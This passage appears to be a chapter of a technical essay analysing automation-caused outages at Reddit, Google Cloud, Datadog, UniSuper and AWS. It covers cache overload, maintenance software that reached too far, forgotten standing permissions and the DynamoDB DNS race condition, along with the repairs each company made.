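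Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give an example that shows how much this matters. A database can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the site can serve 3,000 per second, because only 300 of them reach the database. In general,

$$\text{database load} = \text{requests} \times (1 - \text{hit rate})$$

where the hit rate is the share of requests that the cache answers. If the whole cache fails, the database gets 3,000 requests per second, ten times what it can handle. If a third of the cache is lost and the data was spread evenly, the hit rate falls to 60% and the database gets 1,200, which is still four times too many.

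An overloaded database also keeps the cache from refilling. The software fills the cache with answers from the database, so when a query times out, there is nothing to store. Engineers have to refill the cache gradually, for example by holding back some of the traffic. Reddit's PostgreSQL databases could not handle the sudden increase in reads, and the slides note that the team had to "gently re-warm" the caches. The site therefore remained slow long after the servers were back.

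Slack, a workplace messaging service, had a similar failure in February 2022. *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) describes it in more detail than Reddit gave about its own. Engineers were upgrading the program that registers each server as available, a quarter of the servers at a time. The upgrade restarted the program, and each restart took a server off the register. A control loop then replaced any missing cache server with an empty one. The first two rounds caused no trouble, but the third coincided with the day's peak traffic and overloaded the database.

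Slack's engineers paused the upgrade early on, but this did not help because the database was already too busy for the cache to refill. They had to limit how many users could connect. When they raised the limit too far, the database became overloaded again and they had to lower it. Nolan notes that the control loop was faster than the one it had replaced, and that this made the outage worse because it swapped full caches for empty ones more quickly.

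### Reddit's repairs

Williams concluded that software that takes destructive actions needs sanity checks, that complex procedures need a checklist that colleagues have reviewed, and that servers that hold data should not be under the same automation as servers that don't. By November 2017 Reddit was building a new autoscaler that would refuse to act on too many servers at once. It would also check whether the service on a machine was actually working, which is better evidence of health than an entry in a register.

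Reddit had already put a cap on the length of each queue after another outage in early 2016. A huge comment thread about a news event was slowing down the whole site, so engineers moved it to a separate processing queue. New replies were then processed before older comments that were still waiting in the main queue. The site's repair code detected replies whose parent comments were missing and requested a rebuild of the thread every time someone viewed it. These requests filled the queue system's memory and froze voting, commenting and posting. As in August, automatic repair treated a deliberate change that was only half finished as damage.

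The checklist is the weakest of the August repairs. In *Reading postmortems*, a review of published incident reports, Luu observes that many outages happened even though staff were following a special procedure for risky work, and argues that automation could often have reduced the risk more than extra human steps. Reddit's engineers already had a sensible written plan. The team grasped the problem so quickly afterwards that a reviewer might well have asked what Puppet would do, but the checklist helps only if someone thinks to ask. A cap built into the autoscaler doesn't depend on that foresight, and it applies no matter what started the program.

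A single cap for all servers would not protect the caches, though. In the example from Huang and colleagues, losing 10% of the cache lowers the hit rate to 81% and sends 570 requests per second to a database that can handle 300. Cache servers need a much lower cap than application servers, which supports Reddit's decision to manage them separately.

Nolan (2019), in *What breaks our systems*, classifies the August outage under "automation interactions" and recommends a central service that limits what automation may do. It could cap the number of operations in a given period, set a minimum number of servers, or block cuts in capacity while a service has problems. Nolan would not apply these limits to human operators. She also advises companies to provide easy ways to disable automation and to use them. Reddit's engineers had disabled their autoscaler, but it was switched back on, so companies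 should also check that nothing will re-enable the automation they disable.

In her article on dynamic complexity, Nolan argues that it is probably impossible to work out every way that several control planes could interact, and she cites Reddit as an example of the trouble they cause. She may be right about large systems, but the Reddit outage is not strong evidence, because it involved only two programs and anyone who had searched the central configuration for the autoscaler's name would probably have found the instruction to keep it running. The abstract of a 2026 QCon SF talk on autoscaling recommends "one writer per cluster", meaning that only one controller should be able to change a given cluster. At Reddit, both the engineers and Puppet controlled whether the autoscaler ran.

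Such checks depend on knowing in advance what each program may do. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of automation in communications networks, warns that uncoordinated control loops can keep correcting each other's actions, and that the usual methods for detecting conflicts rely on predefined rules or known dependencies. Puppet's instruction to run the autoscaler was a known dependency because it was written down. If an AI agent finds a service stopped and decides to restart it, its permission to do so may be the only thing engineers could have found beforehand.

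## Google Cloud, June 2019: maintenance software that reached too far

On Sunday 2 June 2019, maintenance software working on one Google site shut down the programs controlling Google's network at several sites. Parts of Google's cloud in North and South America were slow or unreachable for up to four hours and 25 minutes. Unlike Puppet's instruction at Reddit, the permission that allowed this was not written down anywhere. It came from two settings, each harmless by itself, and a bug.

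### How maintenance software stops jobs

Before technicians replace power equipment or extend a network, software clears the affected machines. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2019), every job on Google's clusters has a label that determines how the cluster management software handles it during maintenance. The software usually either moves the job to a machine that is not under maintenance or stops it and restarts it afterwards. For example, a copy of a website should move, while a batch job can wait. Maintenance is rare at any one site but common across Google, so it makes sense to decide in advance how to handle each job.

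The programs that control Google's network are also jobs. They work out routes and program the switches, and they run on servers reserved for them. A dedicated copy of the Borg scheduler manages those servers, according to *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), a later paper written mostly by Google engineers. Google runs several copies of the cluster management software at each site so one can fail without reducing the network's capacity.

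### Two settings and a bug

Three conditions combined to cause the outage:

1. The labels on the network control jobs told the cluster software to stop them during maintenance.
2. The clusters that ran these jobs were eligible for one relatively rare type of maintenance event.
3. A bug in the maintenance software allowed a single event to stop several clusters at once, even at different sites.

A maintenance event of the rare type began at one site at 11:45 Pacific time. The maintenance software's list of what to stop there included the clusters that ran network control jobs. Those clusters also contained control jobs for other sites. The software stopped each cluster as a whole, so it shut down network control at sites that were not under maintenance.

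Each condition could easily have escaped notice. Stopping a job for maintenance is one of the two usual choices, and each site had several clusters, so the network could spare one for a while. Eligibility for the rare event mattered only when such an event came up, and even then a correct program would not have stopped clusters at several sites together. The bug could go unnoticed as long as it never affected clusters that the network depended on. Each was a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until particular circumstances arise. *Google cloud Fails during maintenance*, a short outside summary of the incident, likewise calls the two settings "latent misconfigurations".

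Together they allowed maintenance at one site to switch off network control at several. It is very unlikely that anyone at Google would have approved such a rule, but it could take effect without anyone's approval. Part of the cause may have been a missing setting. *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN* (Krentsel, Saran and colleagues, 2024) describes an outage in which routine maintenance killed network control jobs because a configuration flag was missing. The paper gives no date, but the cause, the large area and the duration of several hours all match June 2019. If it is the same outage, the jobs may have been set to stop only because nobody had specified anything else.

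This delegation was harder to notice than Reddit's. An engineer who checked the label and the list of eligible clusters would still have misjudged what the maintenance software could do, because a bug extended its reach. Anyone reviewing either the label or the rare event types would also have had to ask about the other to see their combined effect. Google Cloud does not record who chose the settings or whether anyone reviewed them together. Krentsel and colleagues observe that major network failures typically involve errors in several components that belong to different teams, which makes such a joint review less likely.

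Google's incident report showed that automation had made the configuration change blamed for the outage, using settings it already had. Three days before that report, and one day after the outage, the Google vice president responsible for reliability had described the change in a way that sounds like an engineer's mistake. *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (Sloss, 2019) said the change was intended for a few servers in one region and "incorrectly applied" to more servers in several.

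Five years later, Liu and colleagues blamed the way Google had divided its systems. Engineers try to separate equipment into failure domains, groups that can fail without taking others down. Google had separate domains for the network control programs, their servers and the switches, but had not accounted for the job scheduler, and a single scheduler managed control programs in several domains. On this view, the bug merely exposed the weakness. That seems right for prevention, since software will always have bugs, but the settings still matter because they determined what the bug could affect.

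Google's reliability engineers write in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, that they have since adopted a framework by Nancy Leveson of MIT to look for such problems. The framework focuses on the interactions between components rather than the failure of individual ones.

### The course of the outage

| Time (US Pacific) | Minutes since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
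| 11:45 | 0 | Maintenance event begins |
| about 11:47 | 2 | Monitoring alerts engineers; first users notice |
| 12:53 | 68 | Google posts its first public notice |
| 13:01 | 76 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the automation |
| 14:03 | 138 | New configuration starts to roll out |
| 15:19 | 214 | Network capacity starts to return |
| 16:10 | 265 | Full service resumes |

According to Sloss, the affected regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity. The remaining capacity could not carry all the traffic, so Google's network dropped large, less urgent transfers to protect small, urgent ones.

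The damage from the outage depended on whether a service could move to another region. Google Search did, and briefly ran slightly slower. YouTube lost 2.5% of its views for an hour, and about 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had trouble with their accounts. Customers whose servers were all in an affected region could not switch. Rented servers in four regions were unreachable, and in the worst of them, Los Angeles, 96.2% of requests to Google's file storage failed. Data Center Dynamics listed Snapchat, Shopify, Vimeo and Discord among the customers affected.

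Halting the automation at 13:01 probably kept the maintenance software from stopping the control jobs again, but it did not restore anything, and engineers still needed more than three hours to bring the network back.

### Why fail static ran out

Google had designed the network to fail static, and it kept running without the control programs, but only for a few minutes. Users began to notice problems between 11:47 and 11:49.

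The switches and cables between sites still worked, but the capacity disappeared because of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. Neighbouring routers send each other short keep-alive messages. Liu and colleagues explain that, under default settings, a router that misses three of these messages in a row treats its neighbour as failed and withdraws the routes through it.

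This is sensible when one machine both sends the messages and carries the traffic, since a dead machine does neither. In Google's network, the program that sends the messages runs on a separate server, so when the maintenance software stopped that program, healthy switches appeared dead. Reddit's autoscaler similarly treated every server missing from its register as failed.

*Orion* (Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google's network control software distinguishes a switch that is known to be unhealthy from one that has merely stopped communicating. If a few switches go silent, the software routes traffic around them, because doing so loses little capacity. If avoiding the silent switches would lose too much capacity, it leaves the traffic where it is, on the assumption that the fault is more likely in the connection to them. But this safeguard is part of the control software,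 so it was no help once that software had stopped running.

Sloss says engineers usually aim to diagnose and correct a problem within a few minutes. If they had met that target, a few minutes of fail static, in which the network runs without its control plane, would have been about enough. Finding the cause alone took 76 minutes, so Google promised to make the network run longer in that state.

A network cannot run on a fixed configuration indefinitely, because conditions change. Krentsel and colleagues recount an incident in which part of Google's network failed static while a maintenance operation was trying to bring capacity back into use. The network kept using its old routes instead of the restored links and stayed severely congested until engineers fixed the original fault. But Ferguson and colleagues report that the network fails static fairly often and that this is almost always the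 right response, so the stronger case is for letting it do so for longer.

Google eventually solved this by adding a second set of routes that rarely change. If the BGP routes disappear, traffic falls back on these static routes, which are less efficient but don't depend on keep-alive messages. When a bug in a load balancer later indirectly caused BGP to withdraw a route, the static routes kept traffic flowing to and from the affected cluster.

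### Recovery tools that needed the network

Engineers got the alert quickly, but their diagnostic tools shared the congested network with other traffic. Google had backup plans, including lowering the priority of less critical traffic and sending engineers to secure facilities built to withstand catastrophes. These plans worked, but they took time. Monitoring data was also unreliable, so staff struggled to tell customers which services were down. The first public notice came 68 minutes after the incident began and said only that Google was investigating a networking issue.

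The tools had presumably worked every day until then. This kind of dependency is easy to miss because it matters only when the network itself needs repair. Alarms can have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues describe another Google outage in which automation mistakenly took many working switches out of service. The monitoring system then shut down its own test programs on the machines behind those switches, so it detected no lost traffic.

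Google now keeps separate emergency ("breakglass") tools for when the normal ones are unavailable. Because engineers seldom need them, bugs in them can survive until an emergency. Bainbridge made much the same point about the manual skills of plant operators. To reduce this risk, Google regularly tests the emergency tools on a small scale and builds them from as much of the everyday tools' code as possible.

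Lost data caused the next delay. Google ran several copies of the network control programs so that some could fail, but at several sites the maintenance software had stopped all of them, and their configuration data was gone. Engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it. The new configuration began to roll out 62 minutes after they halted the automation, and capacity began to return 76 minutes after that.

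A safeguard also delayed recovery slightly. The software controlling Google's private network connections had entered a protective state that blocked changes that might be wrong. This protected existing connections from bad instructions, but in three regions engineers had to take the software out of that state manually, and the connections there did not recover until 16:30.

### What Google changed

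Google kept the maintenance automation switched off until it had safeguards against stopping jobs at several sites at once. It also planned to reconfigure the network control jobs to reject this type of maintenance, and to have each site save its network configuration. Google expected the saved configuration to cut recovery time by a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would reduce the 138 minutes between halting the automation and the first return of capacity to about 14. A longer fail-static period would also help, because engineers could look for the cause before the network became congested.

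The most important repair was to the cluster management software, which would now refuse any request to stop jobs at several sites at once, "regardless of origin". Correcting the labels and the bug dealt with one route to the failure. Because the cluster management software carries out the requests, its check also covers combinations of errors that nobody has thought of, whether the request comes from a maintenance program, an engineer or an AI agent. The drawback is that staff with a good reason to shut down several sites at once need a way around the rule, and somebody has to keep track of that permission.

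Google has since extended the idea to most changes to the networks inside its data centres. Under the system that Liu and colleagues describe, automation can no longer change network equipment directly and must go through a small set of intermediary programs. These programs limit how many changes happen at once, monitor the network's health and block further work if too little capacity would remain. They also generally require traffic to be moved off equipment before it is changed.

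This arrangement faced a similar test when a bug changed the intended configuration of every cluster network in the world. Automation detected the difference and started a huge number of operations to make the switches match it. The intermediary programs let only a few through at a time and alerted staff to the unusual backlog. The changes that went through caused no congestion.

Between 2018 and 2022, serious network incidents caused by such operations fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%, adjusted for the size of the network. The June 2019 outage accounted for 73% of the total duration over those five years. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't prove that the new system caused the improvement, since Google could not run a controlled trial on its customers. They also judge that none of the system's mechanisms would have helped with 16% of the outages they reviewed.

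Krentsel and colleagues found that 52% of the 41 largest outages over four years in one of Google's long-distance networks had a cause involving the control plane. They propose removing the control programs' dependency on other servers, rather than guarding it, by running the programs on the routers themselves. A cluster scheduler could then no longer shut down network control by stopping jobs on those servers. Their prototype worked well in tests, but they expect it to take years of use to show whether the simpler design prevents complex failures.

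## Datadog 2023 and UniSuper 2024: permissions that had been forgotten

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, had its worst outage because of one ordinary setting, whereas Google's 2019 outage took two settings and a bug. Datadog's setting let servers install security updates by themselves, and on 8 March 2023 one such update cut more than half of them off from the network. In May 2024, Google's software deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left a field blank when they created it. In both cases, the software acted on a standing permission, which stays in force until somebody withdraws it, and nobody was thinking about that permission at the time.

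### Two ways to update a server

Datadog runs its service in five regions on three cloud providers. The regions have no direct connections and no common control plane, so a failure in one should stay there. Engineers also introduce changes slowly. According to *2023-03-08 incident* (Bernaille, 2023), a typical update goes to experimental clusters first, then to test clusters, then to one zone of the smallest region and so on, with a wait of a week to a month between steps. In this process, Datadog replaces old servers with new ones that already include the patch instead of patching servers while they run.

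But the servers run Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. Since version 16.04, Ubuntu has installed security updates on its own unless the owner turns this off, according to Launchpad's *Activity log for bug #1686470*, a page from Ubuntu's bug tracker. Datadog had left this on. Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, calls it a "legacy security update channel" and reports that disabling it did not make the company less secure, because the newer process already delivered the same patches.

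Datadog no longer needed the permission after it built a better process for updates, but the permission stayed in place. Earlier automatic updates had been so infrequent and harmless that nobody had a reason to check for it. Ubuntu's default of installing updates automatically is sensible, because most owners of Ubuntu machines have no staged process for patches, and for them an unpatched machine is probably more dangerous than an occasional bad update.

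### How a security patch removed the network

The fault goes back to a change in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. In December 2020 its developers changed the networking component so that it deletes any routing rules it does not recognise each time it starts. Five months later they added a setting to prevent this. The change reached Datadog with Ubuntu 22.04, which it began using in production in November 2022. By March 2023 more than 90% of Datadog's servers ran that version.

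Routing rules decide where a machine sends each packet of data. On Datadog's servers, a program called Cilium adds rules so that applications can reach the network. It also replaces Ubuntu's standard rule for packets addressed to the server itself with a copy that has lower priority. When a server starts normally, the networking component starts before Cilium adds its rules, so there are no Cilium rules for it to delete.

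On 7 March 2023 Ubuntu published a security patch for systemd. Installing it restarted systemd's networking component on running servers, which had not happened at Datadog since the company moved to Ubuntu 22.04. The restarted component deleted Cilium's rules without restoring the standard rule that Cilium had replaced. Each server then sent packets addressed to itself back out to the network, where the cloud provider discarded them.

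The latent fault was in the restart, not in the patch's security fix. Neither a new server nor a rebooted one shows the fault, so months of careful rollout had spread it to nearly every server without revealing it. The patch would probably have done no harm if Datadog's newer process had delivered it, because that process replaces servers instead of restarting components on them.

### Five regions on one schedule

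Datadog's regions failed together because their servers shared a schedule. By default, an Ubuntu server downloads updates twice a day, with a random delay of up to 12 hours, and installs them once a day at 06:00, with a random delay of up to an hour. Datadog's servers were all set to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so servers in every region installed the patch between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. Some servers were unaffected because they ran the older Ubuntu version or had made their evening download before the patch was available.

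The early-morning hour came from a reasonable 2017 proposal, Ubuntu's *Apt updates that are uniformly spread across all timezones*, to have machines install updates between 6 and 7 a.m. local time. This gives owners a predictable hour and spreads updates around the world over the day. However, many cloud servers are not set to local time. Loeung (2017) pointed this out in *apt-daily timer runs at random hours of the day* because so many machines were contacting Ubuntu's download servers at once. The 12-hour random delay reduces the load on those servers, but installation still happens within a single hour.

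Datadog lost about 60% of its servers over an hour, or about 1% per minute, which acted as a crude rate limit. That pace would have given Reddit's engineers time to stop their autoscaler, but Datadog's engineers did not know what to stop.

Monitoring detected a problem at 06:03, and by 06:32 engineers knew the outage was global. According to *2023-03-08 incident* (de Vesine, 2023), responders did not know of any channel that could update all of Datadog at once. They called in the network team, the team that ran the clusters, and the team that had last changed a shared configuration tool. Datadog mostly monitors itself with its own product, so the outage also left them with little data. In the conference talk *The World Blew Up But We're All Okay*, Bernaille and de Vesine (2023) recall that for a full hour the responders had no working model of what was broken. One of their slides for this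 stage reads "This can't happen". Engineers did not identify the automatic upgrades until 11:36, more than four and a half hours after the last servers had installed the patch, partly because they had put recovery ahead of investigation.

What people at Datadog knew before that day is less clear. Bernaille writes that the company had never disabled the upgrades because it had used Ubuntu for years without any issue. This could describe a decision to leave them on, or it could explain in hindsight why nobody made a decision. Lê-Quôc says staff were unaware of the indirect link between regions. Some engineers may well have known the upgrades were on without realising that every region ran them in the same hour.

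### Replacement and recovery

A second standing permission made the outage worse on Amazon's cloud. It lets the autoscaling service replace servers that fail their health checks. By 08:00 the service had replaced about 60% of Datadog's servers in one US region, or tens of thousands of machines. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure left the disconnected servers running.

At first the Amazon region seemed in better shape because new web servers came up within minutes. But Datadog kept many of its databases on disks inside the servers, for speed, and terminating a server destroyed its disk. Hundreds of data systems there lost data, or lost too many of their servers to keep working. On the other two clouds, engineers could restart a server and find its data intact. As at Reddit, automatic replacement did harm when the servers held data, though it worked well otherwise.

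Other control loops then slowed the recovery. New servers on Amazon's cloud needed network interfaces, and the loop that attached them retried thousands of times a minute, according to Bernaille's companion article on the recovery (2023). Amazon refused more than 99% of these requests between 06:00 and 15:00. Datadog had set a limit on such requests, but a bug bypassed it. Meanwhile, because programs were still waiting for a machine, another autoscaler kept adding servers until three clusters reached their maximum of 6,000 each. None of the extra servers could work without a network interface, and each one added to the number of requests. Engineers switched this autoscaler off at 12:20 and began deleting the stuck servers.

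Datadog needed about 13 hours to restore most of its computing capacity and 27 to get every service running. It finished processing the backlog of data after two days, with 450 to 750 people available to work in shifts. The outage cost the company $5 million, according to *Why reliability is hard at scale* (Orosz, 2025).

Datadog disabled the old update channel, set the networking component to leave routing rules alone, and searched its systems for similar channels. Within days, the Cilium team changed its software so that systemd could no longer remove its rules. A later article by de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski, *Failure is inevitable*, argues that such repairs are not enough, because countless other events could disable as many machines. They put the loss at 50–60% of servers, slightly below Bernaille's figure. Customers saw a product that was almost completely down even though 40–50%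 of the servers still worked, they explain, because Datadog had designed its systems to show no data when some was missing. Datadog has since redesigned many of these systems to show whatever data they have.

De Vesine and colleagues are right that no search will find every forgotten permission. A product that works at half capacity also survives faults unrelated to permissions. But withdrawing a permission that no longer serves a purpose takes very little work, while the redesign has taken years.

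### Warnings before and after

Public warnings about this kind of update existed before Datadog's outage. In Launchpad's *unattended updates, missing routes*, a user told Ubuntu's developers in April 2022 that routes had twice vanished after an automatic update, and suspected that a restart of the networking component was the cause. On 30 August 2022 a faulty systemd update stopped Ubuntu servers on Azure from looking up internet addresses. The Stack's *Bad Ubuntu update crashes global Azure Kubernetes services* reports that the trouble began at 06:00 UTC and that Microsoft advised customers to stop automatic updates. That update was for Ubuntu 18.04, an older version than those Bernaille describes at Datadog, so the company had little reason to think it was affected. The incident could still have prompted someone there to check whether automatic updates were on.

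Datadog's detailed articles did not prevent a repeat either. Ubuntu announced another systemd security fix on 9 June 2025, in *USN-7559-1* (2025). The next morning, servers at two other companies lost their network routes. At 06:36 UTC a daily update restarted the networking component on OpenAI's servers, and at the peak about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. Heroku, which hosts other companies' applications, began failing at 06:00 UTC and was down for up to 24 hours for many customers. Heroku does not name the software, but Orosz infers from its Ubuntu version and the timing that the cause was almost identical to Datadog's.

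Heroku (2025) says the update ran "when it should have been disabled", so the company apparently thought it had already withdrawn the permission. It also depended on a vendor to stop the updates. Engineers found the trigger at 13:42, but had to ask the vendor to cancel the token that authorised the updates, which took until 19:18. Heroku's follow-up (2025) says that this vendor had applied the update.

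### UniSuper's one-year term

UniSuper invests over A$135 billion for more than 647,000 members (UniSuper, 2024). It had replaced two data centres in Melbourne with private clouds from Google, which are groups of machines reserved for a single customer. Customers could normally set up a private cloud themselves, but UniSuper had particular requirements for where its capacity should be, so in early 2023 Google staff created one of UniSuper's private clouds with an internal tool.

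Google staff left one field blank while following the company's internal procedures. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system filled the field with a default that was "then unknown", a fixed term of one year, and scheduled the private cloud for automatic deletion at the end. When the term ended, the software deleted it, including hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

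Google's dates do not quite fit. FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after 'unprecedented' outage* reports that members lost access on the evening of 1 May 2024. A one-year term ending then would have begun around the start of May 2023, which is late for "early 2023". Google may have used the phrase loosely, or the software may have acted some time after the term expired.

Leaving a field blank can authorize software to act as effectively as a signature can. UniSuper received no notice, unlike the owners whose jobs Google enrolled in Autopilot by default, and Google's staff did not know that a blank field set a one-year term. UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) quotes Google on 7 May blaming a "previously unknown software bug". Google's fuller account later that month describes software that applied a default and then acted on it. Someone had presumably programmed that default for a reason,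 such as temporary installations, and the software did what that person intended.

Google warns customers before a deletion only if they requested the deletion. This one resulted from the blank field, so the customer got no warning and had no other way of finding out. The system's designers presumably assumed that anyone who set a term would know about it. After the June 2019 outage, Google had made its cluster management software refuse dangerous requests "regardless of origin". Deletion warnings likewise need to go out whether a customer, an employee or a default caused the deletion, because the data is lost in every case.

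Google retired the internal tool in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion. This stopped staff from repeating the mistake but did not remove the term the tool had already set. Google still lists the retirement among its repairs, but the more useful ones came after the outage, when staff reviewed every private cloud for similar terms and corrected the behaviour that had scheduled the deletion. Customers now control such installations themselves, even when they have special capacity needs.

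### Copies that survived and copies that did not

Members could not log in until midday on 9 May, about seven and a half days after the outage began. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* gives the figure as nine days. Most online services, including the mobile app, were back by 13 May, and everything was back by 15 May. In the meantime, members could not check their balances or change their investments online, but the fund kept paying pensions and managing its investments.

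UniSuper had duplicated its systems in "two geographies", but the deletion removed both copies, according to its joint statement with Google on 8 May. Google later specified that the systems were in one private cloud spread over two zones of a single region. The two zones would have protected UniSuper against a fire or a power cut in one of them, but not against deletion, because one expiry date applied to the whole private cloud. Datadog's regions had likewise been separate only in the respects its engineers had considered.

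The backups survived because they were outside the scope of the deletion. Some were in Google's file storage in the same region, and UniSuper had others with a second provider. In May 2024 the fund said these backups had "minimised data loss", and UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) states that no member data was lost. Backups with a second provider also protect against more kinds of failure. Khanduri and De Arkland describe how the hosting company Railway lost access to its disks on Google Cloud when Google Cloud suspended its account in May 2026.

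After an independent audit, UniSuper introduced a manual and a risk system for dealing with suppliers. These may be worthwhile, but they probably wouldn't have helped UniSuper find a blank field in a tool that only Google's staff used.

### What a quiet period can show

The permission in Datadog's case was old and covered any security update on any server. An engineer could have found it by reading the right configuration file. The permission in UniSuper's case was recent and covered only the deletion of one private cloud, but UniSuper had no configuration file it could check. Datadog could therefore have answered all four questions about delegated authority by looking at its own systems, while UniSuper depended on Google for the answers, and Google did not know that it needed to look.

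Years without trouble reassured people at Datadog more than they should have. A server that moved to Ubuntu 22.04 in November 2022 would have run the installer more than a hundred times by March, and none of those runs included a systemd patch. The runs showed that the installer was safe with the updates it had received, but they never tested what would happen when the networking component restarted on a running server. UniSuper's year without trouble was even less informative, because the software could use its authority only once.

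A list of scheduled deletions would have shown up to a year in advance that UniSuper's private cloud was due to be deleted. Datadog could not have had similar notice, because Ubuntu published the patch only the day before the outage. Datadog's engineers could have found the permission to install it at any time, but they would have had to judge the permission by what it allowed, because nothing installed under it so far had looked dangerous.

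## Amazon Web Services, October 2025: automation that could not repair itself

Part of Amazon's cloud failed late on 19 October 2025. The failure began in one database service in Northern Virginia and spread to many others over 14 and a half hours. Gergely Orosz's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services affected, along with thousands of websites. Engineers located the fault in 50 minutes, whereas in Datadog's earlier outage they had needed more than five hours to find out which software had cut off their servers. Amazon had built the automation involved, and the responsible team knew what it did. But the automation was stuck in a state it could not leave, and many of the team's repair tools worked only if it was running.

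### The Planner and the Enactors

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name of an online service into the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it. If DNS returns no address, a computer cannot connect to the service, even when those machines are working.

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. These records have to change whenever Amazon adds capacity, hardware fails or traffic shifts, so two programs keep them up to date. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists which of them should receive traffic and how much. The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service.

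Amazon runs three independent Enactors in three zones, so updates continue if a zone fails. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described them in a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The team gave the Enactors as few dependencies as possible because it might need them for disaster recovery. They take turns using a lock, a marker that only one program can hold at a time. Other Amazon teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors have to work when DynamoDB is down, so they keep theirs in a DNS record.

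Each plan gets its own complete set of records. An Enactor builds the new set alongside the old ones and then points DynamoDB's main record to it. If the plan is bad, an engineer can return to an earlier one by changing that single pointer. Old sets pile up, so after applying a plan, an Enactor deletes the sets that belong to much older plans.

### The race

A race condition is a fault that appears only when several operations happen in a particular order. Howard illustrated this one with made-up plan numbers:

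1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use, which it is.
2. Enactor A tries to get the lock, fails several times in a row, and waits after each attempt. Meanwhile the Planner keeps writing new plans.
3. Enactor B applies plan 145 and starts its clean-up.
4. Enactor A finally gets the lock and points DynamoDB's main record to plan 110. It does not repeat its check, which is now out of date.
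5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old.

The main record now pointed to nothing. Anyone who asked for DynamoDB's address received a valid reply with no address in it.

Orosz asked soon after the outage why one Enactor had been so slow. Amazon's summary mentioned only "unusually high delays", which Howard later called far too ambiguous. The team expected the three Enactors competing for a lock to lose about equally often, but one lost repeatedly, and the waits between its attempts put it further behind.

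How often the Planner wrote new plans also mattered. Most of them reflected added capacity or routine shifts in traffic, which could have waited for hours. Howard thinks the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had written fewer plans. The team has considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies, such as moving traffic out of a failing zone. But the fast lane would rarely be used, so nobody could be sure it still worked.

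Lorin Hochstein, on the blog Surfing Complexity (2025), lists five features that contributed to the outage, all of which Amazon had added for reliability: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an earlier plan. Each still seems reasonable. With a single Enactor, for instance, the failure of one zone could have stopped all updates. The danger came from combining the features, as with Google's two maintenance settings in 2019.

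### Why no Enactor could repair the record

An Enactor would normally have corrected the bad record very quickly by applying the next plan, but a feature meant to help people recover prevented this. Whenever an Enactor changes the main record, it also updates a rollback record so that an engineer can return to the plan last in use. It makes both changes in one transaction, so either both succeed or neither does. Once the clean-up had deleted the active plan, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle that case, so the Enactors could not install a new plan.

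Redundancy helps when a machine or a zone fails, but running three Enactors gave no protection here because all three did the same work and got stuck on the same missing plan.

Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!*, a programmer's critique, argues that this was the actual bug and the race only exposed it. An Enactor should only need to copy the old name into the rollback record and write the new name into the main one. Neither step obviously requires the old name to resolve. If Amazon's description is complete, an engineer who accidentally deleted the active plan's record would have caused the same outage.

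Howard concedes much of this, saying that DynamoDB would have recovered very quickly if the Enactors had kept working. Amazon has not published the code, so outsiders cannot tell why a missing plan stopped them. Fixing the race removes one way to delete an active plan, but an Enactor that tolerates a missing plan can recover however the plan disappeared. In its summary, Amazon promises to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans, but does not say whether Enactors will be able to recover from a missing one.

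Amazon has since looked for similar faults elsewhere. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, announces a tool that combines language models with mathematical logic. It has found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, and Amazon also uses it on DynamoDB. Brooker reports that subtle bugs tend to cluster in code that handles errors and failures, which seldom runs but is critical when it does. The article promotes a product, but the rollback code fits this pattern well.

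### Restoring the address by hand

The team that ran the DNS automation received hundreds of alarms, and engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Howard notes that Amazon very often responds to an outage by adding another alarm, and that in the largest outages the extra alarms get in the way. The DNS records also had long random identifiers, which make no difference to a program but slowed down tired people comparing them around midnight.

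By 12:38 AM Pacific time, engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. They had practised for updates stopping, but their tools relied on a usable Enactor. They could have restored the records without those tools, but they repaired some of the tools first because this made the work faster. By 1:15 AM temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services, and at 2:25 AM the engineers finished installing a working set of records. The repair took 107 minutes, about twice as long as finding the fault.

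Some customers waited up to 15 more minutes because DNS servers had cached the empty answer and kept returning it. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could use those copies throughout the outage, although the copies had fallen behind.

### A backlog with no recovery procedure

DynamoDB's return did not end the outage. Amazon's account gives these main times for the night and the following day, and Howard's talk supplies the one for switching off the DNS automation:

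| Time (US Pacific) | Hours since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | 0:00 | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM | 0:50 | Engineers identify the faulty DNS records |
| 2:25 AM | 2:37 | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 4:14 AM | 4:26 | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the physical-server manager |
| 5:28 AM | 5:40 | The physical-server manager recovers |
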